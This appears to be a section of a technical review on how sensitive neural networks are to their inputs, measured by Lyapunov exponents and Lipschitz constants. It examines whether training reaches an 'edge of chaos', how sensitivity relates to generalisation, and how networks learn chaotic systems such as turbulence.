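With an 18-layer ResNet and ten random starts, LEAwareSGD reached an average accuracy of 69.5 per cent on PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in four styles. Ordinary training reached 57.8 per cent. Some of this gain comes from LEAwareSGD's use of deliberately altered training pictures. AdvST, an earlier method that alters pictures in a similar way, had the next best score, 67.1 per cent. LEAwareSGD also led on two larger collections, by 1.8 and 0.9 percentage points.

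The exponent in LEAwareSGD describes changes to the weights, not the input, so the method's success is not evidence about the input-to-output map. Even for the weights, an exponent near zero needn't mean a special state between order and chaos. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value just below zero, but a learning rate of zero gives an exponent of exactly zero, since a change to the weights then neither grows nor shrinks. A very small learning rate gives a slightly negative exponent in any direction in which the loss curves upwards. At their starting rate for PACS, 0.0005, a direction with a curvature of 10 has an exponent of −0.005 per update. Lowering the learning rate brings this value closer to zero, so a method that only ever lowers the learning rate can approach the edge of chaos just by slowing training down.

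## Does one exponent describe the whole network?

A network has a separate finite-time exponent for each input. Researchers who report a single exponent for a network usually mean an average, which is a fair description only if the values are close together. In trained classifiers they often aren't, because the exponent tends to be large where the network switches from one answer to another and small or negative elsewhere.

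### Ridges along the decision boundary

Kondo, Sunada and Niiyama (2021) applied finite-time exponents to classifiers in *Lyapunov exponent analysis for multilayer neural networks* before Storm and colleagues mapped the exponents in detail. Storm and colleagues trained tanh networks of many widths and depths on a toy problem with two classes of points, one inside a circle and one outside it. They then computed the exponent from the input to the last hidden layer at points all over the plane.

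In narrow, deep networks, a ridge of large positive exponents followed the circular decision boundary between the classes, and the exponents away from it were much lower. Such a network pulls points of the same class together and pushes points on opposite sides of the boundary apart. In deep networks the direction of greatest stretch was at right angles to the ridge, so an input near the boundary is most sensitive to small changes that move it straight across.

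On the ridge, the total stretch stopped growing once the networks were deep enough. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the output to change by about 1 between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary. The stretch is therefore roughly 1 divided by the distance between those points. If the 36,000 training points filled a square with sides of length 2, neighbours would be about 0.01 apart and the stretch would be about 100. With more training points, neighbours would be closer together and the ridge would be higher.

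A network that stretches small input differences by a factor of 100 has an exponent of 0.46 if it has ten layers and 0.046 if it has a hundred. The exponent on the boundary of a deep network can therefore be close to zero just because the task fixes the total stretch.

In the centre of the plane, far from the boundary, the logarithm of the total stretch was roughly

ln N − C L

where N is the width, L is the depth and C is a positive constant fitted to the measurements. Extra layers lower this background and extra width raises it. The ridge disappears when the background reaches its level, at a width that grows exponentially with depth. If C were 0.5, ten more layers would multiply this width by about 150.

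Beyond that width, every input has nearly the same exponent, so one number describes the network. Such a network instead relies on its random hidden weights, which spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes. Storm and colleagues confirmed this in networks with two hidden layers by training only the output weights. The classification error fell as the layers got wider, though it stayed above that of fully trained networks.

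### Exponents and mistakes

Storm and colleagues also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on the MNIST digits, to an accuracy of 98.88 per cent. To plot the 784-dimensional inputs in two dimensions, they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the output, retrained only that layer and the output layer, and used the two neurons' values as coordinates. The digits formed ten clusters. Exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and clearly positive around them.

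The network misclassified test digits with large exponents more often, and its predictions for them were less certain. To measure uncertainty, Storm and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights, averaged their predicted probabilities and calculated the entropy of the average, which is high when the networks' predictions differ or are individually uncertain. This entropy rose with the exponent. They then gradually changed a picture of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent started low, rose as the picture approached the boundary between the two classes and fell again on the other side.

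These results show that accuracy within a single network doesn't peak among the inputs whose exponent is zero. They don't show that a network with lower exponents would make fewer mistakes. An ambiguous digit is hard to classify and also lies near the boundary, where the exponent is large, so large exponents may accompany errors without causing them.

Exponents also vary between inputs in larger networks. *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* maps zones of contraction and expansion for a 50-layer ResNet, using one photograph from each of 1,000 classes, and for a small language model, using film reviews.

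### Does training bring the average to zero?

The 2023 preprint by Storm and colleagues reports one of the most direct observations supporting the claim that training brings networks to the edge of chaos. They initialised networks with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons, setting the weight variance to the critical value, about 18 per cent below it, or about 22 per cent above it. Before training, the exponents were mostly negative in the network with the smallest weight variance. After training, the exponents were centred on zero in all three networks.

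The version Storm and colleagues published in 2024 adds two conditions. The final distribution doesn't depend on the starting variance as long as the starting exponent isn't too large, and it centres on zero only if the network is narrow enough. In networks trained on MNIST, the mean became positive and the spread shrank towards zero as the width grew.

They argue that a network learns by building ridges, so it needs both positive and negative exponents, and the distribution must therefore centre on zero. But it follows only that the distribution must extend to both sides of zero. A network with 90 per cent of its exponents below zero and 10 per cent above would also have ridges, and its mean could be well below zero.

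Their own measurements in the plane also suggest that the mean depends on the shape of the network. As a narrow network gets deeper, the exponent on the boundary falls towards zero, while the exponent in the centre approaches −C. Most inputs lie away from the boundary, so the mean should become negative. Widening the network raises the mean, which passes through zero at some width. A mean of zero at eight layers of 50 neurons may therefore be due more to that combination of depth and width than to a general tendency of training.

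Other trained networks have clearly positive exponents. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) trained tanh networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST, and gradient descent pushed the exponent further and further above zero. In their earlier paper, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, all 80 of the pre-trained ImageNet classifiers they measured had a positive exponent, as did their smaller MNIST networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, whichever of four initialisation rules they used.

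The results don't necessarily conflict. Vock and Meisel's networks were 20 times as wide as those in the preprint, and Storm and colleagues found that width makes the mean exponent positive. Vock and Meisel also measured to the output, whereas Storm and colleagues stopped at the last hidden layer. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that training brings the mean exponent to zero.

Vock and Meisel then tried to hold their networks' exponent at zero. After each step of gradient descent, they compared how much the output of randomly chosen neurons varied across a batch of pictures with how much the pixels varied. They strengthened some of a neuron's incoming weights if its output varied less than the pixels, and weakened some if it varied more. Without gradient descent, this rule brought the exponent to about zero whether it started above or below zero. Combined with gradient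 descent, the rule could keep the exponent near zero, but test accuracy fell as the rule got stronger. The most accurate network trained without the rule and had the largest exponent.

The rule doesn't use the labels, and its weight changes partly opposed those of gradient descent, so it may have reduced accuracy by undoing what the network had learned. In their earlier paper, Vock and Meisel instead added a penalty to the loss that grew with the exponent's distance from a target. That also brought the exponent to about zero, and accuracy on MNIST improved.

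### What an average of zero can hide

A 16-layer network could have an exponent of −0.05 for 90 per cent of inputs and +0.45 for the other 10 per cent. Its mean exponent would be zero, which would normally mean that small changes to an input keep their size. But this network would shrink a small change to a typical input to about 45 per cent of its size, and magnify a small change to one of the sensitive inputs about 1,300 times.

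The result also depends on whether the average is taken before or after the logarithm. Averaging the exponents would place this network at the edge of chaos. Averaging the stretches first gives about 134, whose logarithm, divided by 16, is 0.31, which would make the network strongly chaotic. The Lipschitz constant, which depends on the worst input, is at least 1,300.

Storm and colleagues warn in their preprint that even when the average exponent is zero, some inputs may have large positive exponents, which can make training fail. Initialising a finite-width network at the theoretical edge of chaos therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be stable for every training example.

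### One set of decisions, many exponents

Panahi and colleagues asked when a ridge of large exponents must follow the decision boundary. Their simplest case is the ideal classifier for two equally common classes that form bell-shaped clouds. This classifier's logit and probability differ greatly in sensitivity. Let σ be the spread of each cloud, D the distance between the clouds' centres, and r an input's distance from the boundary halfway between the centres, positive on the side of class 1.

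The logarithm of the odds in favour of class 1 is the squared distance to the centre of class 0 minus the squared distance to the centre of class 1, divided by 2σ². The quadratic terms cancel, which leaves a straight line:

log odds = (D/σ²) r

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the logit equals the log odds, so the optimal logit has the same slope, D/σ², everywhere and no ridge. Converting the logit to a probability creates a ridge, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1.

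Squared error with targets of −1 and +1 is lowest when the output equals the average target at each input, which is tanh(Dr/2σ²). This curve flattens on both sides, so the ridge appears at the output itself.

The next table shows the values these formulas give for the earlier example, with centres 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1. Each logarithm is divided by ten, as for a network with ten layers.

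| Where the measurement stops | On the boundary | At the centre of a cloud | Average over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, cross-entropy | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Output, squared error | +0.07 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| Probability, cross-entropy | 0 | −0.66 | −0.67 |

The classifiers in all three rows make the same decisions and get about 97.7 per cent of new inputs right. Only the probability on the boundary gives an exponent of zero, and only because the centres are 4 units apart (D = 4). If they were 6 units apart, that exponent would be positive too.

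These formulas describe a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, which real training only approximates. Panahi and colleagues checked how close training comes by training a network with four hidden neurons on 20,000 points from two clouds. The steepest slope of the network's probability was 0.507, while the predicted value was 0.5.

### Boundaries with low exponents

A boundary between two classes can have unusually low exponents if there is a third class nearby. Panahi and colleagues studied clouds whose centres are all the same distance apart. With three classes, the two that meet at a boundary each have probability a there, and the third has 1 − 2a. The value of a falls from close to one half far from the third class to one third at the point where all three classes meet.

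On the boundary, the sensitivity of the probabilities is proportional to a, so it is lowest where the classifier is least certain. Moving off the boundary can raise or lower it. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, a short step towards one of the two leading classes changes them to about 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, and the formulas give a 7 per cent drop in sensitivity. If they are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, a step of the same length changes them to about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29, and the sensitivity rises by 7 per cent.

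Panahi and colleagues proved that the boundary switches from a valley to a ridge as a rises past about 0.379. As predicted, a small network trained on three clouds had a valley at a = 0.35 and a ridge at a = 0.40. The direction of greatest stretch points straight across the boundary on both sides of the switch, so it is a more reliable sign of a boundary than the size of the exponent, at least in this model.

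### Sensitivity that the output ignores

Storm and colleagues measured exponents at the last hidden layer, where the location of the ridge is less certain. A change in the input can strongly affect a hidden layer without affecting the output. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden neurons that respond to an input x with tanh(x) and tanh(2(x − 1)). The output uses only the first neuron, so the decision boundary is at x = 0. The hidden layer stretches a small change by a factor of 1.01 at the boundary but 2.04 at x = 1, where the output has already started to flatten out.

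They also showed that this hidden sensitivity can change a great deal with almost no change in accuracy. They trained a small network on the "two moons" problem, in which the classes form interlocking crescents, and then continued training two copies. One copy kept the ordinary loss, and the other had added penalties on stretching away from the boundary and on stretching that does not affect the output. In the ordinary copy, 924 of 4,813 test points had a larger hidden stretch than the nearest point on the boundary, compared with 6 in the penalised copy. The two copies classified 96.94 and 96.96 per cent of the test points correctly.

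### Networks with continuous depth

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a network with skip connections whose layers merge into a continuous flow, so its state follows a smooth path for a fixed time T. Christian Kuehn and Tobias Wöhrer mapped the exponents of two such networks in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. One follows a single rule throughout, and the other follows five simpler rules in turn. Both learned the two-moons problem and had a ridge of large exponents along the decision boundary. The ridge didn't match the boundary exactly because the exponent left out the final linear layer, which also helps decide the class.

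In a network without distinct layers, the exponent is a rate per unit of time, so its size depends on the researcher's choice of time scale. Kuehn and Wöhrer used T = 10 and computed in steps of 0.1. An exponent of 0.3 per unit of time in their networks is therefore 0.03 per computing step, and the total stretch is a factor of about 20 either way.

The exponent also depends on which part of the path the measurement covers. In the network with a single rule, the exponents were largest over short windows at the start, and the curved boundary appeared as a ridge only after about half the total time. In the other network, the first fifth of the path mainly stretched inputs far from the centre of the picture, and the maps for each of its five rules didn't show how the five combine to form the final ridge.

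Kuehn and Wöhrer then penalised large exponents during training. When the penalty covered the whole path, the single-rule network's exponents fell almost everywhere, but its predictions barely changed because the final linear layer made up for the weaker stretching. When the penalty covered only the first fifth of the path, the ridge near the centre disappeared. The network still separated the two crescents, but with a wider band of uncertain predictions between them.

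### What a reported exponent has to specify

Researchers who report that a network has an exponent of zero need to specify which inputs they measured, because test photographs, random noise and points on the decision boundary can give values of opposite sign. If the result covers many inputs, they should also specify whether it is a mean of exponents, the logarithm of a mean stretch or a maximum. The spread matters as much as the mean, because only a narrow spread would justify using a single number.

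A report of an exponent has to give the first and last layer of the measurement. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, the layer exponents of the smaller Pythia language model, when untrained, fell from 1.20 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last, after subtracting the growth of the signal, so an exponent for the first half of the stack would not describe the second. The report should also name the training loss for a classifier, and it should always give the number of layers so that readers can calculate the total stretch.

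## Is there a best level of sensitivity, or is less always better?

Edge-of-chaos theories predict that test loss is lowest at an intermediate sensitivity and rises on either side. Statistical learning theory, which derives guarantees about new data from how well a network fits its training data, gives no such optimum. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, treats the generalisation gap as growing in proportion to the Lipschitz constant. If nothing else affected test loss, a strongly ordered network would always beat one at the edge of chaos.

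Among networks that fit their training data equally well, the less sensitive ones usually generalise better. But a network needs some sensitivity to fit the data at all, so restricting it too tightly also raises the test loss. There is therefore a best level of sensitivity, which depends on the task, the amount of data and the units of the network's output.

### Sensitivity relative to the margin

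A classifier's margin on an example is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. If a picture shows trousers, and the logits are 5 for trousers, 3 for a dress and less than 3 for every other class, the margin is 2. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong.

The margin and the Lipschitz constant K together limit how easily the answer can change. Moving the input by a distance r changes the difference between two logits by at most √2 K r, so no change smaller than

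margin / (√2 K)

can alter a correct answer. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 1, this safe distance is about 1.4. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives a margin of 20 and a constant of 10, and the safe distance is still 1.4.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used this ratio to bound the error on new data. Choose any threshold γ. With high probability, the error rate is at most the share of training examples whose margin is below γ, plus a small remainder and a term that grows roughly as

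R / (γ √n)

where n is the number of training examples. R is the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, multiplied by a correction factor. For a ReLU network that product is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant.

Without R, the bound would be invalid, as the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. Multiplying the logits by a million would make every positive margin a million times larger without changing the classifier's answers, and the bound would then wrongly imply that the classifier makes almost no errors.

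Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, using CIFAR-10 photographs. Their estimate of the Lipschitz constant kept growing during training even after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. The growth disappeared once they divided the estimate by the margins. A network's sensitivity can therefore rise past any particular value, including one, without affecting how well it generalises. With random labels, the margins were much smaller relative to R, as the bound would suggest for a task where no network can generalise.

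The bound is an upper limit, so only experiments can show whether the less sensitive of two networks will do better.

### Thousands of networks that fit their data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) reported the largest such experiment in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks ranged in width from 1 to 65,536 and in depth from 2 to 65, with five activation functions and five optimisers. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses the 2,160 networks that classified every training picture correctly, so the generalisation gap in accuracy equals the test error.

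For each test picture, they computed the Jacobian of the class probabilities and took the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then averaged the results. Unlike the Jacobian norm elsewhere in this reference, this average isn't divided by √N, so a value of one has no special meaning.

The generalisation gap rose with this sensitivity, with no reported peak or dip, and the same held on the other three datasets. In pairs of networks that differed in a single respect, both the gap and the sensitivity were lower with correct labels instead of random ones, augmented training pictures, ReLU instead of an activation function that levels off, and small random batches instead of the full dataset.

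This is good evidence against a peak among networks that fit their data. It can't rule one out more generally, because the comparison left out networks with too little sensitivity to fit their training pictures. If there is a peak, those are the networks that more sensitivity would help.

Part of the relationship may also be built into the measure. Novak and colleagues derive that the sensitivity of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to

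p (1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is either 0.99 or 0.01. A network that is unsure about many test pictures therefore has a high average sensitivity, and it will usually also get more of them wrong. The same measure using logits, which leaves out this factor, was less predictive. The factor also explains why some misclassified pictures had a sensitivity many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones: the network was confidently wrong about them.

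*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the result to convolutional networks. It found that a network's response to random changes in the input predicted test loss, even when measured before training. Dropout and batch normalisation reduced both this response and test loss.

### Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks

The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network takes too long to compute, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded it. Their lower bound is the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change to any training example, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

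The method was tested on a toy problem in a plane, with three overlapping classes and a ReLU network trained until it made no errors. The method put the network's Lipschitz constant between 136 and 389. The largest stretch among a million points spread over the plane was 144, close to the lower limit. The steepest places were near the decision boundary, as in the maps of Storm and colleagues. A constant of at least 136 is far above one, regardless of the network's depth.

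For a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the two limits differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the upper limit was around 10²⁷. As in the Pythia language models, multiplying the layers' strongest stretches greatly overestimates the stretch of the whole network, so the lower limit is more useful.

Training raised the lower limit on sensitivity 63-fold in fully connected networks with layers of 256 neurons, and 40-fold in those with layers of 65,536. The growth of the logits under cross-entropy would explain some of this, but Khromov and Singh saw a similar rise with squared error.

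When convolutional networks of increasing width were trained on CIFAR-100, their Lipschitz bounds rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as the networks got wider still. The test loss followed the same course, a pattern known as double descent. The widest networks were therefore less sensitive and had lower test loss than those of intermediate width, which again favours less sensitivity among networks that can fit the data.

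More recent measurements are consistent with this. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) compares ways of training networks with a small certified upper limit on sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest limit, 13.6, was the most accurate, at 83 per cent, while the one with the highest, 35.5, scored 77 per cent. On ImageNet, 18-layer ResNets reached 66 per cent with a limit of about 52,500 and only 35.5 per cent with one of about 195,600. Lower limits went with higher accuracy within each task, but the limits were thousands of times higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

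### Networks with a constant of one

The simplest way to test whether a Lipschitz constant of one is ideal would be to build networks with that constant. Researchers do build such networks, mainly to guarantee that small malicious changes to an image can't change the answer. They choose one for convenience, because a stack of layers that each have a constant of at most one also has a constant of at most one, at any depth.

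*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant to one restricts how steep its output is but not where the boundaries between classes lie. Dividing the logits by the classifier's Lipschitz constant brings the constant to one without changing any decisions, so accuracy and resistance to attack stay the same.

Béthune and colleagues use orthogonal weight matrices and an activation function called GroupSort2, which only reorders its inputs by sorting them in pairs. Like the orthogonal linear network, a stack of such layers of equal width has a finite-time exponent of zero at every input. Real networks also have layers that change the width, and these layers can lose some input directions.

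They trained one of these networks on CIFAR-100 with random labels, and it fitted 99.96 per cent of them. Random labels are unrelated to the pictures, so a network that has memorised them can only guess on new pictures. Therefore neither a Lipschitz constant of one nor a stack of layers with a zero exponent guarantees generalisation.

The accuracy of these networks on real labels depends on a setting of the loss called the temperature, τ. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, and a network output f(x), the loss is

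−log σ(y τ f(x))

where σ turns a logit into a probability. Only the product τ f(x) matters, so training a network with a limit of 1 at τ = 30 is the same as training one with a limit of 30 at τ = 1. With the usual τ = 1, a network with a limit of one can't produce confident probabilities. It lowers its loss by keeping a distance from the bulk of each class, at the expense of unusual examples. Béthune and colleagues think that this default explains much of the poor reputation of such networks.

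With a well-chosen loss setting, a small convolutional network reached 88.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. In networks trained on 2 to 100 per cent of the training pictures, a low temperature gave a small generalisation gap but limited the accuracy the networks could reach, while a higher temperature needed more pictures to close the gap. The paper describes an unconstrained network as the limit of a very high temperature.

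By 2026, networks of this kind had reached a billion parameters. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8 percentage points above earlier methods. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly with a margin large enough to guarantee that no change up to a given size could alter the answer. The gain is therefore in robustness more than in ordinary accuracy.

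### Turning the limit up and down

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the peak directly in *LiST*. They trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under different fixed limits on the Lipschitz constant, keeping the loss temperature at one. The table shows some of their results. Calibration error is low when a network's confidence matches its accuracy, for instance when it is right about 80 per cent of the time that it is 80 per cent confident. The column for attacks gives the accuracy when an algorithm may change each picture by a distance of up to 0.5, and the last column gives the certified accuracy for a distance of 0.14.

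| Limit on the constant | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| none | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% | not available |

None of the four measures is best at a limit of one. Ordinary accuracy is lowest there and highest with no limit, though the unconstrained network also had a somewhat different architecture. The other measures are best at intermediate limits. Among those in the table, robustness is best at 4 and calibration at 32.

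Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) found similar results for transformers in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained 800 small transformers to continue text by Shakespeare, using various methods to restrain the weights. The lowest validation loss, 1.20, came from a network with a Lipschitz limit of about 6, while one with a limit below 2 reached 1.29. (They measure distances differently from Chiron and colleagues, so their limits aren't directly comparable.) At a larger scale, a tight limit greatly reduced accuracy. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a limit of 10 predicted 21.2 per cent of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unrestricted one.

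To match the unrestricted network, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. This is a guaranteed upper bound on the network's sensitivity, not a measurement of it. On a sample of text, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted network, so it was operating very far from the worst case. Even so, networks with a guaranteed bound near one can't currently perform well on this task.

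### Smooth fits need many parameters

How little sensitivity a network can get away with depends on its size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that any function with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise warrants must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(n d / p)

where d is the dimension of the inputs. The formula leaves out logarithms and a factor for how closely the function fits.

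Their argument is roughly that, in many high-dimensional datasets, a function with a small Lipschitz constant K takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A family of functions with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/K², which gives the formula.

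To fit a million examples in 100 dimensions, a network with a million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10, while one with 100 million parameters could have a constant of about 1. In general, fitting n examples in d dimensions smoothly takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all. This agrees with Khromov and Singh's finding that, past a certain point, wider networks are less sensitive.

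Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to real data with, in their words, "a few leaps of faith". Because images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, Bubeck and Sellke guessed a dimension of 15 to 150 for the MNIST digits. A smooth fit would then need between a million and ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by others, networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, ten to a thousand times as many as such networks had in 2021.

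Later work has made the theorem more general. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without the assumption that smooth functions are nearly constant on the data, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) supplies explicit constants. These constants show that the law is far from predicting a particular value. The formula includes a factor of 1/512, and for fitting 0.1 below the noise level with 95 per cent confidence, the theorem applies only with about 2.4 million examples or more, compared with the 60,000 in MNIST.

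Bubeck and Sellke's law applies to networks that fit noise. They note that its conclusion need not hold if training stops early, and they call its relationship with generalisation an open problem. Still, the law makes it unlikely that one Lipschitz constant is ideal in every case, since the smallest constant that allows a close fit changes with the size of the network and the dataset.

### How an optimum arises without an edge

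Jacobian regularisation makes the opposing pressures explicit. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + μ ‖J‖²

Here ‖J‖ is the size of the Jacobian at the training examples and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Such penalties go back to 1991, according to the overview by Panahi and colleagues. They differ in how they measure the Jacobian's size. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares several, including the largest singular value and a newer one that penalises the most sensitive single output. Chiron and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant, which has a similar effect but sets a hard cut-off.

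The penalty alone is smallest when J is zero and the network gives the same answer to every input, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls the degenerate limit. Only the need to fit the data prevents this. Vock and Meisel's penalty pulled the exponent to about zero and improved accuracy on MNIST, but this result doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Without the penalty, their networks would have had positive exponents, so any penalty that reduced sensitivity somewhat might have helped.

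A simple calculation shows where the balance falls. The test loss is the training loss plus the generalisation gap. Suppose that the training loss falls by the same amount every time the permitted constant K doubles, and that the gap grows in proportion to K/√n, as in the bounds. The test loss is then

c − a ln K + b K/√n

for some positive numbers a, b and c. The first varying term favours more sensitivity and the second favours less. The sum is smallest at

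K = (a/b) √n

Neither term alone has a peak or dip, and neither involves chaos. The best K grows with the amount of data because more examples make a sensitive function less risky.

Chiron and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula. Their method starts from any limit and adjusts it after each epoch until rescaling the logits would no longer reduce the loss on held-out pictures. Limits that started between 0.01 and 10 ended within 3 per cent of each other. The team repeated the experiment with smaller training sets. The last column below gives the formula's predictions, with a/b set to 0.155 to match the largest set.

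| Training pictures | Limit the method settled on | (a/b) √n |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The agreement is surprisingly close for such a crude formula. It doesn't confirm the two assumptions separately, and the method's limit is best only with respect to rescaling, so a different limit could still give a lower test loss. But the optimum clearly changes with the amount of data, and the formula puts it at one for a training set of about 42 images. It also changes with the task, since the method settled on 25.0 for CIFAR-100 and 14.7 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

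An optimum at a fixed point between order and chaos shouldn't move like this. The comparison isn't exact, because Feng and colleagues measure sensitivity over repeated passes to a hidden layer, while Chiron and colleagues limit the sensitivity of a single pass to the logits. Still, the trade-off would also produce the minimum in test loss that Feng and colleagues saw in their small networks, though it doesn't predict that the Jacobian norm is one at that minimum.

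Depth can also make such an optimum appear to be at the edge of chaos, because stretching by a factor of 34.7 over 100 layers gives a Lyapunov exponent of only 0.035 per layer.

The older version of this trade-off uses the number of weights instead of sensitivity. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that adding weights reduces the error from a model being too simple but increases the error from it being too flexible. It also notes that successful networks often have far more weights than this trade-off would suggest. Using sensitivity avoids this problem, because the widest networks can be less sensitive than medium-sized ones.

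Networks that predict a quantity can't freely rescale their output as classifiers can, and Béthune and colleagues accept that a Lipschitz constant of one restricts them. If the true output changes three times as fast as the input, such a network must get it wrong. Novak and colleagues likewise warn against extending their results to problems such as weather forecasting, since those results depend on natural images keeping their labels under small changes.

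## Can a network with an exponent near zero learn a chaotic system?

A network that imitates a chaotic system has to be very sensitive to its input. Molinaro and colleagues argue that networks struggle with turbulence because a network with a Lyapunov exponent near zero can't amplify small differences the way a turbulent flow does. Part of this explanation is correct, but that part doesn't require an exponent of zero, and some networks have learned chaotic systems, including their positive exponents.

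### Why a network would predict the average

Two almost identical states of a turbulent fluid soon develop into quite different flows. Engineers therefore often want statistics, such as the mean and variance of the velocity at each point. They get them by running a slow simulation from many slightly different starting states. Molinaro and colleagues wanted to replace the simulation with a neural network.

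Let S be the simulation's map from a starting state u to the flow at a later time, Ψ the network's version of that map, and δ a tiny random change to the starting state. The output S(u + δ) varies widely with δ. The insensitivity hypothesis is that the network's output barely changes, so that Ψ(u + δ) ≈ Ψ(u). The average squared error over all the tiny changes then splits into two parts:

|Ψ(u) − mean of S(u + δ)|² + variance of S(u + δ)

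The network can't affect the second part, and the first is smallest when the network predicts the mean. Suppose the velocity at some point ends up at +1 for half of the starting states and −1 for the other half. Predicting +1 every time gives an average squared error of 2, and predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Training on squared error therefore favours 0, a velocity that never occurs. Such predictions also have almost no variance across slightly different starting states.

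### A zigzag too fast to follow

Molinaro and colleagues illustrate the argument with a map whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. The map is a smooth function m plus a zigzag that swings from −1 to 1 and back N times over the interval. Each swing changes the output by 2 over a width of 1/(2N), so the zigzag's slope is ±4N. As N grows, the outputs near any input become evenly spread between m − 1 and m + 1.

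They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 2,048 points of this map, using squared error. With enough training it fitted slow zigzags accurately, but for fast ones it returned roughly the mean, m. Even the fastest zigzag, with N = 50 and a slope of 200, had about 40 training points per oscillation, so the network didn't fail for lack of data.

If m is constant and the network's Lipschitz constant is limited to K, the best fit is a smaller zigzag with slope K, whose height is K/(4N) times the true height. With N = 50, a limit of 1 leaves 0.5 per cent of the height and a limit of 100 leaves half. A limit of 1 would flatten even the slowest zigzag, with N = 1, to a quarter of its height, so the networks that fitted the slow zigzags must have had Lipschitz constants well above one. The toy problem supports the idea that training limits a network's sensitivity, but not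 the idea that the limit is one.

### How a diffusion model recovers the spread

Molinaro and colleagues' own system, GenCFD, is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They add random noise to a simulated flow and train a network, the denoiser, to recover the clean flow from the noisy one, the starting state and the amount of noise. To generate a new flow, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

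The denoiser also trains on a squared error and is assumed to be just as insensitive to tiny changes in the starting state. But its second input, the noisy flow, contains information about which of the possible flows to recover.

In the toy problem with m = 0, the outputs near any input are evenly spread between −1 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noisy value is 0.6, the best guess at the clean value is 0.6, wherever the input lies on the zigzag. If the noisy value is 1.1, the best guess is about 0.95, because no clean value exceeds 1. Outputs generated from different random numbers are then spread evenly between −1 and 1, which is the right distribution.

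A diffusion model can produce varied flows here only because its denoiser can't follow how sharply the flow changes with the starting state. The simulation gives exactly one flow for each starting state, and Molinaro and colleagues prove that the denoiser with the lowest possible loss would return that flow and ignore the noise. With unlimited sensitivity, a diffusion model would therefore be as deterministic as the ordinary network. For this reason, their main theorem assumes an upper limit on the denoiser's Lipschitz constant. The denoiser's error is then at most proportional to that limit times the distance between the simulated distribution of flows and the true one.

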